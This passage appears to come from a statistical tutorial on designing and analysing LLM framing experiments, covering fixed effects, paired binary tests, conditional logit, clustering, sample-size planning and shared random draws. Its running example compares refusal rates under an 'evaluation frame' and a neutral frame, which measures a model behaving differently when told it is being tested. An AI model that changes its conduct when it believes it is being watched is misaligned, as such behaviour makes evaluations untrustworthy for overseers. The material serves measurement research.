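They fitted one regression for each model, set-up and score, with an intercept for every filing. Demeaning removed the 3,575 intercepts and left nine coefficients to estimate, one for each persona, or five in the memory set-up, one for each user profile. They kept only filings with a valid response in every condition, so each filing had ten responses in the first two set-ups and six in the memory set-up, and each coefficient is the average difference from the neutral score on the same filings.

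These are the effects on the evidence score for two personas and four of the models:

| Model | Short seller, persona retrieval | Short seller, neutral retrieval | Long-only, persona retrieval | Long-only, neutral retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.74 | −0.72 | +0.22 | +0.17 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.36 | −0.33 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.23 | −0.20 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
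| gemma-4-31B-it | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.01 |

Most of the effect remained when the personas read identical excerpts. For four of the personas (the three above and an investor concerned with environmental and social issues), Asaad and colleagues divided the effect under neutral retrieval by the effect under persona retrieval. The ratio averaged 69% across the twelve models and ranged from 44% to 89%. So scores differed between personas mostly because the models interpreted the same evidence differently, and partly because they had seen different evidence.

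The 69% averages ratios of absolute values, so an effect that reverses direction counts as retained. In gemma-4-E4B-it, which has the highest ratio of any model, the long-only persona's effect went from +0.02 to −0.03, which counts as more than 100% retained. The average also weights small and large effects equally. Summing the sizes of the published effects before dividing gives about 81%, or 80% if reversed effects count against the total, so the conclusion doesn't depend on these flaws. A more important limitation is that the personas' searches found similar excerpts, with a median overlap of about 0.66, where 1 means identical, so retrieval had limited room to make a difference. A system whose searches differed more could give a different split.

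Describing the outlook as the user's reduced its effect much more than fixing the excerpts did. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the short seller's effect of −0.195 under neutral retrieval fell in size to 0.045 when a neutral analyst served a user worried about losses. Across the models, the median reduction for this pair was 73%. The profile and the persona are worded differently, so this comparison changes more than who holds the outlook. A smaller experiment separated the change of role from the two-score output format, and the profile's effect was still 16% to 39% of the persona's under either format.

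An average over thousands of filings can also hide large differences between them. On one Coca-Cola report, the gap between the long-only investor's score and the short seller's fell from 1.20 under persona retrieval to 0.50 under neutral retrieval, which is 42% of its original size. But Asaad and colleagues chose this filing because it had the largest gap under persona retrieval, and a gap picked for being extreme will usually be smaller in any other set-up. A pattern across many filings is better evidence of variation. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect that remained in the memory set-up was two to four times as large for small companies as for large ones.

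### What the intercepts leave in

A set fixed effect cannot remove anything that changes along with the factor. Suppose the outcome also depends on some other feature $x$ of the prompt, such as its length, with coefficient $c$. If $x$ is larger by $\delta_i$ in the treated prompt of set $i$, then in a balanced design

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat b\,] = b + c\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average of the $\delta_i$. More sets make the estimate more precise but leave the second term untouched.

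The filings study has several such features. The short-seller persona states an occupation and also tells the model to "probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk". The neutral persona includes the instruction "reason only from the evidence shown to you", which the other nine lack. A coefficient of −0.20 is therefore the effect of replacing one whole description with another, and part of it could come from the missing instruction. The 3,575 intercepts can't remove that part, because every filing has the same pair of descriptions. The researchers could have added the instruction to all ten personas, or tested a short seller with no list of things to look for.

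In the economics study, the irrelevant passage adds a median of 37 words to problems with a median length of 226. Akimitsu's estimate combines the effect of misleading content with any effect of a longer prompt. Separating them would require a sham passage of the same length.

Differences in timing can cause the same problem. *Fixed-Effects Models for Causal Inference in Longitudinal Cluster Randomized and Quasi-Experimental Trials* (Lee and Li, 2026) studies trials in which whole groups, such as hospitals, switch to a treatment at different times. A separate intercept for each group removes confounding from anything about the group that stays constant over time, but without randomisation the analyst must assume that nothing else changing within the groups is confounded with the treatment. If the neutral runs all come before the evaluation runs and the provider updates the model in between,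 the intercepts don't remove the confounding caused by the update.

### When runs are uneven and effects vary

Failed calls, refusals by a provider's filter and the use of existing logs can all leave some sets with more runs in one condition than in the other. The regression and the mean within-set difference may then give different answers. Let set $i$ have $n_i$ runs, of which a share $p_i$ are in the treated condition. After demeaning, the indicator is $1-p_i$ for treated runs and $-p_i$ for the others, and its squares add up to $n_ip_i(1-p_i)$. The same algebra as before gives

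$$\hat b = \frac{\sum_i n_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i}{\sum_i n_i p_i(1-p_i)}, \qquad d_i = \bar y_{i1}-\bar y_{i0}.$$

The regression estimate is a weighted average of the within-set differences, with the most weight on sets that have many runs split evenly between conditions.

Take two items with ten runs each. The first has five runs in each condition and a true effect of zero. The second has one run in one condition and nine in the other, and a true effect of 20 points. Their weights are $10\times0.5\times0.5=2.5$ and $10\times0.1\times0.9=0.9$. Ignoring noise, the regression gives

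$$\frac{2.5\times 0+0.9\times 20}{2.5+0.9}=5.3 \text{ points},$$

although the average effect on the two items is 10 points.

The weights are sensible if the effect is the same for every item. Any set of weights then gives the right answer on average, and the regression puts more weight on the less noisy differences, since the variance of the noise in $d_i$ is proportional to $1/[n_ip_i(1-p_i)]$. In the lopsided table of four requests at the start, pooling turned a rise of ten points into a fall of 34, but the regression with set intercepts recovers a rise of exactly ten.

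When effects vary, more data does not bring the regression estimate closer to the plain average. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) shows this in a simulation of a related problem, where the analyst knows only each unit's probability of belonging to a group. The plain average effect was 1, but units with more weight had larger effects, so the weighted average was 1.36. The estimator was almost unbiased for the weighted average, and with 500 observations its 95% intervals contained that value 95% of the time. An analyst who used it to estimate the plain average would therefore be too high by about 0.36 on average.

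*Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (2018) describes how ordinary regressions that adjust for differences between units distort estimates by giving smaller groups larger weights. If only a few runs use the evaluation frame, the coefficient tends towards the average effect for the kind of items that received it. The paper also derives weights that correct this distortion. Arkhangelsky and Imbens (2018), in *The Role of the Propensity Score in Fixed Effect Models*, point out that weighting observations by the inverse of their probability of treatment would remove bias from comparisons between treated and untreated units.

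With matched sets, an easier remedy is to compute each $d_i$ and average them with equal weights. In the example this gives the correct 10 points, but the second item's difference depends on a single run in one condition and counts for half of the estimate. If individual runs are equally noisy, the standard error is about 13% larger than the regression's. This loss of precision is usually acceptable when the question is about the average item. A large gap between the two estimates is a sign that the effect varies across items.

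An item with runs in only one condition lacks overlap, and neither method can use it. Its $p_i(1-p_i)$ is zero, so it gets no weight in the regression, but the software gives no warning and may still count it among the observations. Lee and Li find that the time periods of their trials are weighted in a similar way, with periods that have no untreated groups contributing nothing, and they describe the result as an effect for the "overlap population".

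With set intercepts alone, no effect gets negative weight. Adding intercepts for a second grouping, such as the week of the run, can change this. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) shows that regressions with intercepts for both groups and periods can give some effects negative weight, so the coefficient may be negative even though every individual effect is positive. Running every item in every condition each week avoids this by balancing the weeks too.

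### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many outcomes have only two values, such as refused or answered. Suppose an analyst runs 200 items once under an evaluation frame and once under a neutral frame, with these invented results:

| | Refused under neutral | Answered under neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused under evaluation | 66 | 30 | 96 |
| Answered under evaluation | 14 | 90 | 104 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

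The model refused 48% of the items under the evaluation frame and 40% under the neutral one, a difference of 8 points. The difference comes entirely from the 44 discordant pairs, those whose two outcomes differ, since $(30-14)/200=0.08$. The other 156 pairs are concordant. The standard error of the difference is

$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{(30+14)-\frac{(30-14)^2}{200}} = 0.0327,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 to 14.4 points.

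If the analyst treated the two columns of responses as independent samples, the estimate would still be 8 points, but the interval would run from about −1.7 to 17.7 and include zero. The formula for independent samples assumes that an item's outcome under one frame is unrelated to its outcome under the other. In this table, these outcomes have a correlation of 0.56 because the model tends to refuse the same items under both frames. That shared variation cancels in the difference, so counting it as noise makes the interval too wide.

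McNemar's test uses the discordant pairs to test whether the frame has any effect. If it has none, a discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The statistic compares the split with what a fair coin would produce:

$$\frac{(30-14)^2}{30+14}=5.8 .$$

The corresponding p-value is 0.016, while an exact calculation from the coin-toss probabilities gives 0.023. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, conclude that the exact test is too conservative and favour the asymptotic test or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Here the mid-p value is also 0.016. The choice matters more when there are few discordant pairs. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which compares systems that label medical papers, switches to the mid-p version when there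 are fewer than 20 such pairs.

The table needs one pair of runs per item. If the analyst ran each item ten times under each frame, it's better to compute each item's refusal rate under both frames and analyse the 200 differences. Treating the runs as 2,000 separate pairs would be a mistake, because runs on the same item resemble one another.

The regression with set intercepts also gives 8 points for this table. It is a linear probability model when the outcome is yes-or-no, so its fitted values can fall below 0 or above 1. For the 66 items that the model refused under both frames, the fitted refusal probability is 1.04 under the evaluation frame and 0.96 under the neutral one. *Analysis of 1:1 Matched Cohort Studies and Twin Studies, with Binary Exposures* (2012) describes this as a disadvantage of models for risk differences. It would matter for predicting the outcome of a particular item,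 but the estimated difference still exactly equals the mean paired difference.

### Two odds ratios from the same table

Many researchers prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes because its predicted probabilities stay between 0 and 1. It measures effects in odds, the probability of refusal divided by the probability of an answer. From the totals in the table, the odds of refusal are 96/104 under the evaluation frame and 80/120 under the neutral one, so the odds ratio is 1.38. This is the marginal odds ratio, which describes how the frame changes the odds for the whole collection of items.

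A model with an intercept for each item asks instead how the frame changes the odds for a given item. Write

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{if}=1)}{P(Y_{if}=0)} = a_i + \psi z_f ,$$

so that the frame multiplies every item's odds by $e^{\psi}$. If $\pi_{i1}$ and $\pi_{i0}$ are the item's refusal probabilities under the two frames, the chance of a refusal only under the evaluation frame is $\pi_{i1}(1-\pi_{i0})$, and the chance of one only under the neutral frame is $(1-\pi_{i1})\pi_{i0}$. Dividing the first by the second gives

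$$\frac{\pi_{i1}/(1-\pi_{i1})}{\pi_{i0}/(1-\pi_{i0})} = \frac{e^{a_i+\psi}}{e^{a_i}} = e^{\psi}.$$

Because the intercept cancels, the two kinds of discordant pair should occur in the ratio $e^\psi$ to 1 for every item. The estimated conditional odds ratio is therefore 30/14 = 2.14, with a 95% interval of about 1.14 to 4.04.

Both 1.38 and 2.14 are correct. They differ because odds ratios don't average the way differences do. Suppose half the items have a refusal rate of 10% under the neutral frame and 50% under the evaluation frame, while the other half go from 50% to 90%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1 in the first half and from 1 to 9 in the second, so the odds ratio is 9 for every item. Overall, the refusal rate rises from 30% to 70%, and the odds ratio is $(7/3)/(3/7)=5.4$. Every item appears under both frames, so there is no confounding. The difference in refusal rates is 40 percentage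 points in each half and overall.

If the conditional odds ratio is the same for every item but baseline rates differ, the marginal odds ratio is closer to 1 than the conditional one. Two studies could therefore report different marginal odds ratios for the same frame only because one used a more varied set of requests. This is a good reason to report the difference in percentage points alongside any odds ratio, and to say whether the odds ratio is marginal or conditional.

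### Why one dummy per pair goes wrong

Fitting the model with item intercepts by ordinary logistic regression, with a dummy variable for every pair, overestimates the effect. On the 200 pairs it gives an odds ratio of 4.6, the square of the correct conditional estimate.

The error comes from estimating the intercepts. For a concordant pair, the best-fitting intercept is infinite, positive if the model refused both times and negative if it answered both times, and the pair tells the regression nothing about $\psi$. For a discordant pair, the fitted probabilities of the two runs must add up to 1, and this happens when $a_i=-\psi/2$. Let $q$ be the fitted probability of refusal under the evaluation frame, so that its odds are $q/(1-q)=e^{\psi/2}$. The probability under the neutral frame is then $1-q$. A pair refused only under the evaluation frame has likelihood $q\times q$, and a pair refused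 only under the neutral frame has likelihood $(1-q)\times(1-q)$. The whole likelihood is

$$q^{2\times30}(1-q)^{2\times14},$$

which is largest at $q=30/44$. Hence $e^{\hat\psi/2}=30/14$, and

$$e^{\hat\psi}=\left(\frac{30}{14}\right)^2=4.6 .$$

Adding pairs doesn't reduce the bias, because each new pair adds an intercept that the regression has to estimate from only two responses. Statisticians call this the incidental parameters problem. *An Asymptotic Result of Conditional Logistic Regression Estimator* (2020) attributes the proof that the ordinary coefficient is twice the conditional one for matched pairs to Andersen's work of 1980, and cites later proofs that this still holds when the model includes other variables. More runs per item let the regression estimate each intercept more precisely, and with dozens of runs in each condition the bias should be small.

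The linear model avoids the problem because demeaning removes the intercepts exactly. Lee and Li show that models for the logarithm of the expected outcome can avoid it too. These models estimate a ratio of rates, which for the 200 pairs is 48% divided by 40%, or 1.2.

### Conditional logit and the pairs it drops

Conditional logistic regression, or conditional logit, fixes the problem by using only how the refusals are distributed within each pair, given their total number. If a pair has exactly one refusal, the probability that it came under the evaluation frame is $e^\psi/(1+e^\psi)$, which doesn't contain $a_i$. If a pair has no refusals or two, the total determines both outcomes, so these concordant pairs don't affect the estimate. With no other variables in the model, the estimate of $e^\psi$ is the 30/14 already calculated.

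Under this model, the 156 of 200 pairs that the method drops provide no usable information about the odds ratio without further assumptions about the intercepts. They do affect the difference in refusal rates. If the analyst added 800 items that the model always answers, the conditional odds ratio would stay at 2.14, but the difference would shrink from 8 points to 1.6. The analyst needs the difference to estimate how many more refusals users will see.

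Restricting an analysis to items whose results can change narrows the question it answers. Akimitsu reports that the irrelevant passage caused a loss of 12.6 points among responses with a difficulty rating. Excluding combinations of model and problem that had no correct answer in ten attempts without the passage raises the loss to 17.1 points. The study rightly keeps the full sample for its main result. Selecting on the control responses also exaggerates the effect slightly, for the same reason that runs used for sorting should not also serve as outcome data.

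Tennenbaum and Kapelner (2026), in *Improved Conditional Logistic Regression using Information in Concordant Pairs with Software*, propose a way to use the discarded concordant pairs. Their method uses these pairs to estimate how other measured variables affect the outcome, then turns the estimates into a prior, a starting distribution that the discordant pairs update. In simulations with 50 pairs and one measured variable, the method raised the chance of detecting a real effect from 7.8% to 16.8% when the model's linear form was correct. With 250 pairs, the chance rose only from 54.2% to 55.3%. Part of the small-sample gain arises because the ordinary conditional test was far too cautious, with a false-positive rate of 1.6% instead of the intended 5%.

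Tennenbaum and Kapelner's medical example is less persuasive than it looks. They estimate the effect of ageing on heart disease by comparing the first and last examinations, about twelve years apart, of 2,971 patients in the Framingham Heart Study. Conditional logit discards 91% of the pairs and gives a p-value of 0.9995, while the new method finds a clear effect. But the outcome is whether a patient has ever developed heart disease, which can hardly go from yes to no, so nearly all of the 253 discordant pairs probably changed from no to yes. If so, the ratio of pairs that changed in that direction to pairs that changed in the other is close to infinite, which makes the standard p-value unreliable and would explain the enormous variance they report for conditional logit. McNemar's test would easily have detected such a one-sided split.

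The proposal does not help with exact prompt clones, because the other variables enter the conditional likelihood only through their difference within a pair, which is zero for clones. It could help with near-duplicates that differ in measured ways, such as length, provided those features affect the outcome in the same way in concordant and discordant pairs.

### Random intercepts

A random-intercept model also gives each item its own intercept, but treats the intercepts as draws from a common distribution, usually a normal one. It estimates the centre and spread of that distribution instead of 200 separate intercepts. This avoids the incidental parameters problem and allows the concordant pairs to contribute to the estimate. In Tennenbaum and Kapelner's simulations with 50 pairs and a correct linear form, a random-intercept model detected the effect 11.5% of the time, compared with 7.8%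 for conditional logit.

The random-intercept model assumes that the intercepts are unrelated to the condition. Running every item equally often in every condition guarantees this, since easy and hard items then appear equally under each frame. The assumption is doubtful in logs, where users may tend to add a test-like framing to requests that the language model already refuses. If they do, the random-intercept estimate mixes differences within sets with differences between them, which brings back some of the bias that matching was meant to remove. Fixed intercepts avoid this problem because they allow any relationship between an item's baseline and its condition.

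Random intercepts are preferable in a balanced experiment when the analyst also wants to learn about the items. Fixed effects for each set absorb everything constant within it, so a regression that includes them can't estimate how much more often a model refuses harmful requests than harmless ones. It can estimate whether the frame affects the two kinds differently, because the frame varies within each set. A random-intercept model can estimate both, and can predict refusal rates for new requests from the same population.

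A mixed model can also include a random slope, which gives each item its own effect and pulls the noisiest estimates towards the average. This helps when each item has only a few runs, because some raw differences will be large by chance. With 200 pairs of single runs, though, each item's difference can only be −1, 0 or 1, and the analyst would need several runs per condition to tell real differences between items from noise.

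## Measuring uncertainty and choosing the sample size

The precision of an estimated effect depends on what would change if someone repeated the study. They could collect new responses to the same prompts, reword the sentence that describes the evaluation frame, or choose new requests. Each of these changes would move the estimate, and the standard error should account for every source of variation that the analyst's claim is meant to cover.

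### Runs, wordings and items

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variation in benchmark scores into two parts. Prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question, and averaging over more runs reduces it. Data noise comes from which questions were sampled, and more runs on the same questions don't reduce it. Studies of framing have another source of variation, the wording of the condition. "Internal safety evaluation" is one of many phrases that could be used to tell a model it is being tested, and another might have a larger or smaller effect.

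If the claim covers just the prompts used, only prediction noise matters. Wang's example is a driving test with published questions, where the learner needs to answer only those questions. If the claim is about how evaluation frames affect responses to harmful requests in general, the analysis has to treat both the requests and the wordings of the frame as samples.

Neglecting this is an old mistake. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) credits Clark with first describing it, in 1973, as the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Researchers tested particular words or sentences and drew conclusions about language in general, although a different selection might not have shown the effect.

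Długosz and colleagues find the same problem in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that has 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics questions, with new names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper reports that 25 models did worse on the variants and concludes that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Because the 5,000 variants come from only 100 questions, they provide less information than 5,000 independent questions would. When Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the models and allowed for this, the change in accuracy was statistically significant for eight, before any correction for running 20 tests. For four of those eight, it was no longer significant once they adjusted for the variants' larger numbers. The other 12 models may still have done slightly worse, since 100 questions could be too few to detect a small drop.

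Using set fixed effects does not mean committing this fallacy, despite the name. The fixed effects remove each item's baseline from the estimate, but the effect $\tau_i$ still differs from item to item, so new items would give a different average. An analyst can include set fixed effects and still use a standard error that accounts for the items being a sample.

### Dividing calls between items and runs

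Suppose an analyst tests $N$ items with $K$ runs per condition. Let $s_b$ be the standard deviation of the true effects across items, and $s_w^2$ the average variance of a single run around its prompt's expected outcome. An item's observed difference is its true effect plus the noise in two averages, each with variance $s_w^2/K$. The variance of the mean paired difference is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\tau)=\frac{s_b^2}{N}+\frac{2s_w^2}{NK}.$$

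Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula of the same form for two models that answer the same questions.

For planning, take $s_b=0.20$, which means that effects typically lie about 20 percentage points from their average, and $s_w^2=0.25$. The second figure is deliberately cautious, since it is the highest variance a yes-or-no outcome can have. An analyst with 2,000 calls could divide them as follows:

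| Items | Runs per condition | Variance from items | Variance from runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.00200 | 0.0005 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00040 | 0.0005 | 3.0 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.00020 | 0.0005 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 | 0.0005 | 2.3 |

The variance from runs depends only on the total number of calls, so it is the same in every row, and spreading the calls over more items always lowers the standard error. With 20 items, as in Burnat and Davidson's pilot, and effects that vary this much, the standard error would be at least 4.5 points no matter how many runs the analyst added.

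Items are not free, though, because someone has to write them and check their equivalence. If preparing one item costs as much as $c$ runs, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

$$K=\frac{s_w}{s_b}\sqrt{c}.$$

With the planning values and an item that costs as much as 16 runs, the best choice is ten runs per condition.

Once the data are in, the analyst can estimate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the observed item differences by $\sqrt N$, which captures both terms. The ordinary standard error from a regression with set intercepts doesn't capture both, because it treats variation in the effect as if it were independent noise in each run. For 100 items and ten runs, it would be about 2.3 points instead of 3.0.

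The same quantities determine the number of items needed. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$ at the 5% level, Miller's formula becomes

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(s_b^2+2s_w^2/K)}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a five-point effect would take 440 items with five runs per condition (4,400 calls), or 283 items with ten (5,660 calls).

The planning values should come from a pilot or from earlier data. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise after pairing, across many benchmarks and pairs of models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing and averaging over runs cut the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between two and four. Item difficulty is probably at least as similar for one model under two frames as it is for two different models, so repeated runs should be worthwhile in framing studies too.

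If the answer is a single token (one of the pieces of text a model produces), the analyst can remove the run noise entirely by reading the model's probability for that token instead of sampling it. Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. Miller shows that when the probability of a correct true-or-false answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature 0 rounds each probability to 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions. Temperature 0 would also distort framing effects by turning a shift from 45% to 55% into a change from never to always and hiding a shift from 60% to 90%.

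### Wordings shared by every item

If every item uses the same sentence for the evaluation frame, any peculiarity of that sentence affects all of them, and adding items won't average it out. Let $s_v$ be the standard deviation of the frame's average effect across its possible wordings. With $V$ wordings, the variance gains a term $s_v^2/V$. If $s_v=0.04$ in the design with 200 items and five runs, this term raises the standard error from 2.6 to 4.8 points with one wording. Using four wordings, each on a quarter of the items, reduces it to 3.3 points without any extra calls.

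*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows in simulations that confidence intervals that ignore such shared choices contain the true value less often as the number of items grows. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these choices.

The size of wording effects is hard to predict. In Messing's safety application, differences between the three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small models. They combined five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols. For a substantial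 share of questions, the supposedly irrelevant differences between versions accounted for more than half of the explained variation.

Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that crosses the choices likely to vary, then projecting the standard error for different designs. For the safety benchmark, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions reduced it only a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of one of each. A matched comparison would probably need fewer judges, since a judge's harshness cancels out of the difference if it is the same in both conditions.

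### Clustering and the design effect

Runs that share an item tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. When each cluster has $m$ runs, the variance of an overall average is larger than for independent runs by a factor called the design effect:

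$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) asked four models with web search to recommend estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities. Each model answered each of 120 prompts five times, and about a quarter of the 2,400 responses named an individual. With 20 responses per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.258, the design effect is 5.90, so the 2,400 responses give about as much information as 407 independent ones.

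This correction is right for comparisons between prompts. A question about estate agents can't also be a question about insurance, so if one category's prompts happen to attract names, that accident stays in the difference. Every prompt went to all four models, however, so a prompt's general tendency to attract names cancels when the models are compared. For two equal groups with $n$ runs in total and outcome variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the difference is

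$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]\ \text{ between prompts,}\qquad \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}\,(1-\rho)\ \text{ within prompts.}$$

If all 2,400 runs were split evenly between two groups, Żatuchin's figures would give a standard error of 4.3 points for a comparison between prompts and 1.5 points for a comparison within prompts. Treating every run as independent would give 1.8 points, which is too small for the first comparison and too large for the second. The within-prompt formula assumes that the effect is the same for every prompt. If the effect varies, the formula must again include the term $s_b^2/N$.

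Items can form clusters too. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error of a model's score. In a framing study, requests built from the same template or document would belong to one cluster. With $N$ items and observed differences $d_i$, the clustered standard error of the mean difference is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\hat\tau)\Big)^2}.$$

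The inner sum adds the deviations within cluster $c$ before squaring, so deviations with the same sign build up and those with opposite signs offset each other.

### When there are few clusters

The clustered standard error formula is reliable only with many clusters, and with nine or twenty it tends to underestimate the standard error. Żatuchin compared nine English prompts with their exact translations into the local language. The English prompts produced a name in 36.7% of responses and the translations in 15.6%. Fisher's exact test, which treats the 360 responses as independent, gives p = 0.0000073, but correcting for clustering raises p to 0.074.

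The simplest remedy is a paired t-test using one difference per item. It allows for the uncertainty in the standard error by using a larger multiplier, which for nine items is 2.31 instead of 1.96.

A cluster bootstrap redraws whole items with replacement, keeping each item's runs and paraphrases together, and recalculates the effect thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Żatuchin found that redrawing individual responses instead made intervals about a third too narrow. Even a correct cluster bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few items. With nine items, its interval would typically be about 20% narrower than the t-test's. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) cites simulations in which clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction were more accurate than bootstrapping for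 groups of related questions.

A permutation test avoids estimating a standard error. If the frame has no effect on any item, each item's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The analyst flips the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Nine pairs have $2^9=512$ combinations, and Żatuchin's 21.1-point difference gives p = 0.095. English prompts probably produce more names, but nine pairs are too few to confirm this. Five sets cannot give a significant result at the 5% level, however large the effect, because the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

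An analyst can also shuffle individual runs within each item, as Żatuchin did to compare the models. This tests for a difference on the prompts used. The test can reject the null hypothesis even if the effects would average zero over a larger population of items, so claims about that population should be tested by flipping whole items.

### When simulated respondents read the same words

*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) studies a case where the usual paired test fails badly. A model plays shoppers, or personas, each with a stated age, job and income. Each persona reads a customer's message about buying either sneakers or boots and says whether it would also be interested. The researchers write each message in several paraphrases, called perturbations, and repeat each question several times.

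The usual analysis calculates each persona's preference and applies a sign test, which checks whether the split between sneakers and boots could have come from tossing one fair coin per persona. But the personas all read the same paraphrases, and a phrasing that makes one persona more likely to say yes tends to do the same to the others. Their preferences are therefore not independent, which the sign test requires.

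Helm and Priebe split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message into two halves and compared them, so there was no difference in message to detect. With 50 personas, the sign test was still significant in more than half of the samples for most of the ten models, and in up to 72% for one. With ten personas, the rates were mostly between 20% and 30%, so adding personas made false positives more common.

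Their alternative first averages over all personas, leaving one difference for each pair of paraphrases, and then flips the signs of those differences. On the sneaker comparison, this test gave false positives at most 8% of the time for any model and design.

The sign test fails when paraphrasing shifts the two messages separately, as in the sneaker comparison, where each half contains different sentences. The paper's equations do not quite explain this failure, because they give matching paraphrases of the two messages the same shift, which would cancel in the difference and leave the test valid. Matched sets cancel most of the influence of the request's wording, but the evaluation frame's wording appears in only one condition, so it needs to be sampled.

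With a limited budget, Helm and Priebe advise adding perturbations before adding personas or replicates (repeated runs of the same question). In their simulations, the best division was usually ten perturbations for every persona and replicate. With 50 personas played by Mistral's 8B model, moving from five perturbations and 20 replicates to 20 perturbations and five replicates raised the chance of detecting a difference between sneakers and boots from 16% to 67%.

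That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because five perturbations cannot produce a p-value below 0.0625. The 16% probably arises because the procedure samples sign flips at random instead of using all 32, so its estimated p-value sometimes falls below 0.05 by chance. The minimum p-value also means that the paper's theorem that enough personas will reveal any effect, whatever the number of perturbations, cannot hold for five or fewer perturbations.

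The advice is still sound when wording is the main source of variation, since only more wordings reduce $s_v^2/V$. However, the test treats the personas as fixed. A claim about other personas, or about other requests in a framing study, also needs a good number of personas or requests. A model with random effects for these and for wordings can account for both sources of variation, much as *A validity-guided workflow* does for items and separate sessions with a model.

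Any analyst can use the sneaker comparison as a check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar one, comparing two samples from the same model. The analyst would give half of the neutral condition's wordings a false label, run the full analysis, and repeat this many times. If much more than 5% of the runs show an effect, the standard errors are too small.

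### Using the same random draws

Run noise also shrinks if both conditions use the same random numbers. Suppose a model refuses a request 40% of the time under a neutral frame and 50% under an evaluation frame. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and produces a refusal if the number is below the refusal probability. With a shared draw, the two outcomes differ only when the number falls between 0.4 and 0.5, so the variance of the difference is $0.1-0.1^2=0.09$. With separate draws, the variance is $0.24+0.25=0.49$. If every item had this much run noise, a study with 200 items, five runs per condition and $s_b=0.20$ would have a standard error of 1.7 percentage points with shared draws and 2.6 with separate draws.

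The technique is known in simulation research as common random numbers, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes several recent versions for language models. Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply it to every token. At each step, the sampler adds a random number to the log-probability of every candidate token and picks the highest total, and the two models under comparison receive the same random numbers. This leaves each model's own distribution of answers unchanged. If $R$ and $R'$ are their scores,

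$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate}}(R-R')=\operatorname{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R-R')+2\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R,R').$$

On computer science questions, comparing two Llama models with shared draws took 40% fewer samples for the same accuracy, and up to 75% fewer when the models were very similar.

Benz and colleagues compare two models on one prompt, but the identity should also apply to one model on two prompts. Sharing draws reduces the variance if the scores tend to rise and fall together. *Cord* (2026) proves that shared draws never increase the variance when both arms have the same distribution of outcomes, but this guarantee does not extend to two different prompts.

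To share random draws between two sets of answers, the analyst needs to control the sampler, either through a seed that the provider honours or through access to the token probabilities. At temperature 0 there are no draws to share. Sharing draws also doesn't help when the two sets of answers have little in common, as Benz and colleagues found for very different models. In long responses the benefit probably fades once the texts diverge, because the same random number then applies to a different choice.

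Sharing draws is safe for differences in averages, but it changes any measure that depends on how individual responses are paired. Benz and colleagues show that it alters how often one model's answer beats another's and can even change a ranking of several models. The conditional odds ratio from the earlier table of 200 pairs also depends on the pairing. With shared draws, every discordant pair in the example with 40% and 50% would be a refusal under the evaluation frame, so the estimated ratio would be infinite, although the true odds ratio is 1.5.

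### Testing many effects

A study with several frames, outcomes and models can easily involve dozens of tests. If 20 independent tests use a 5% threshold and no effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests of whether changes to patients' gender or writing style affected medical decisions more than neutral edits did, and found five significant results. If there were no effects, an uncorrected 5% threshold would produce six false positives on average.

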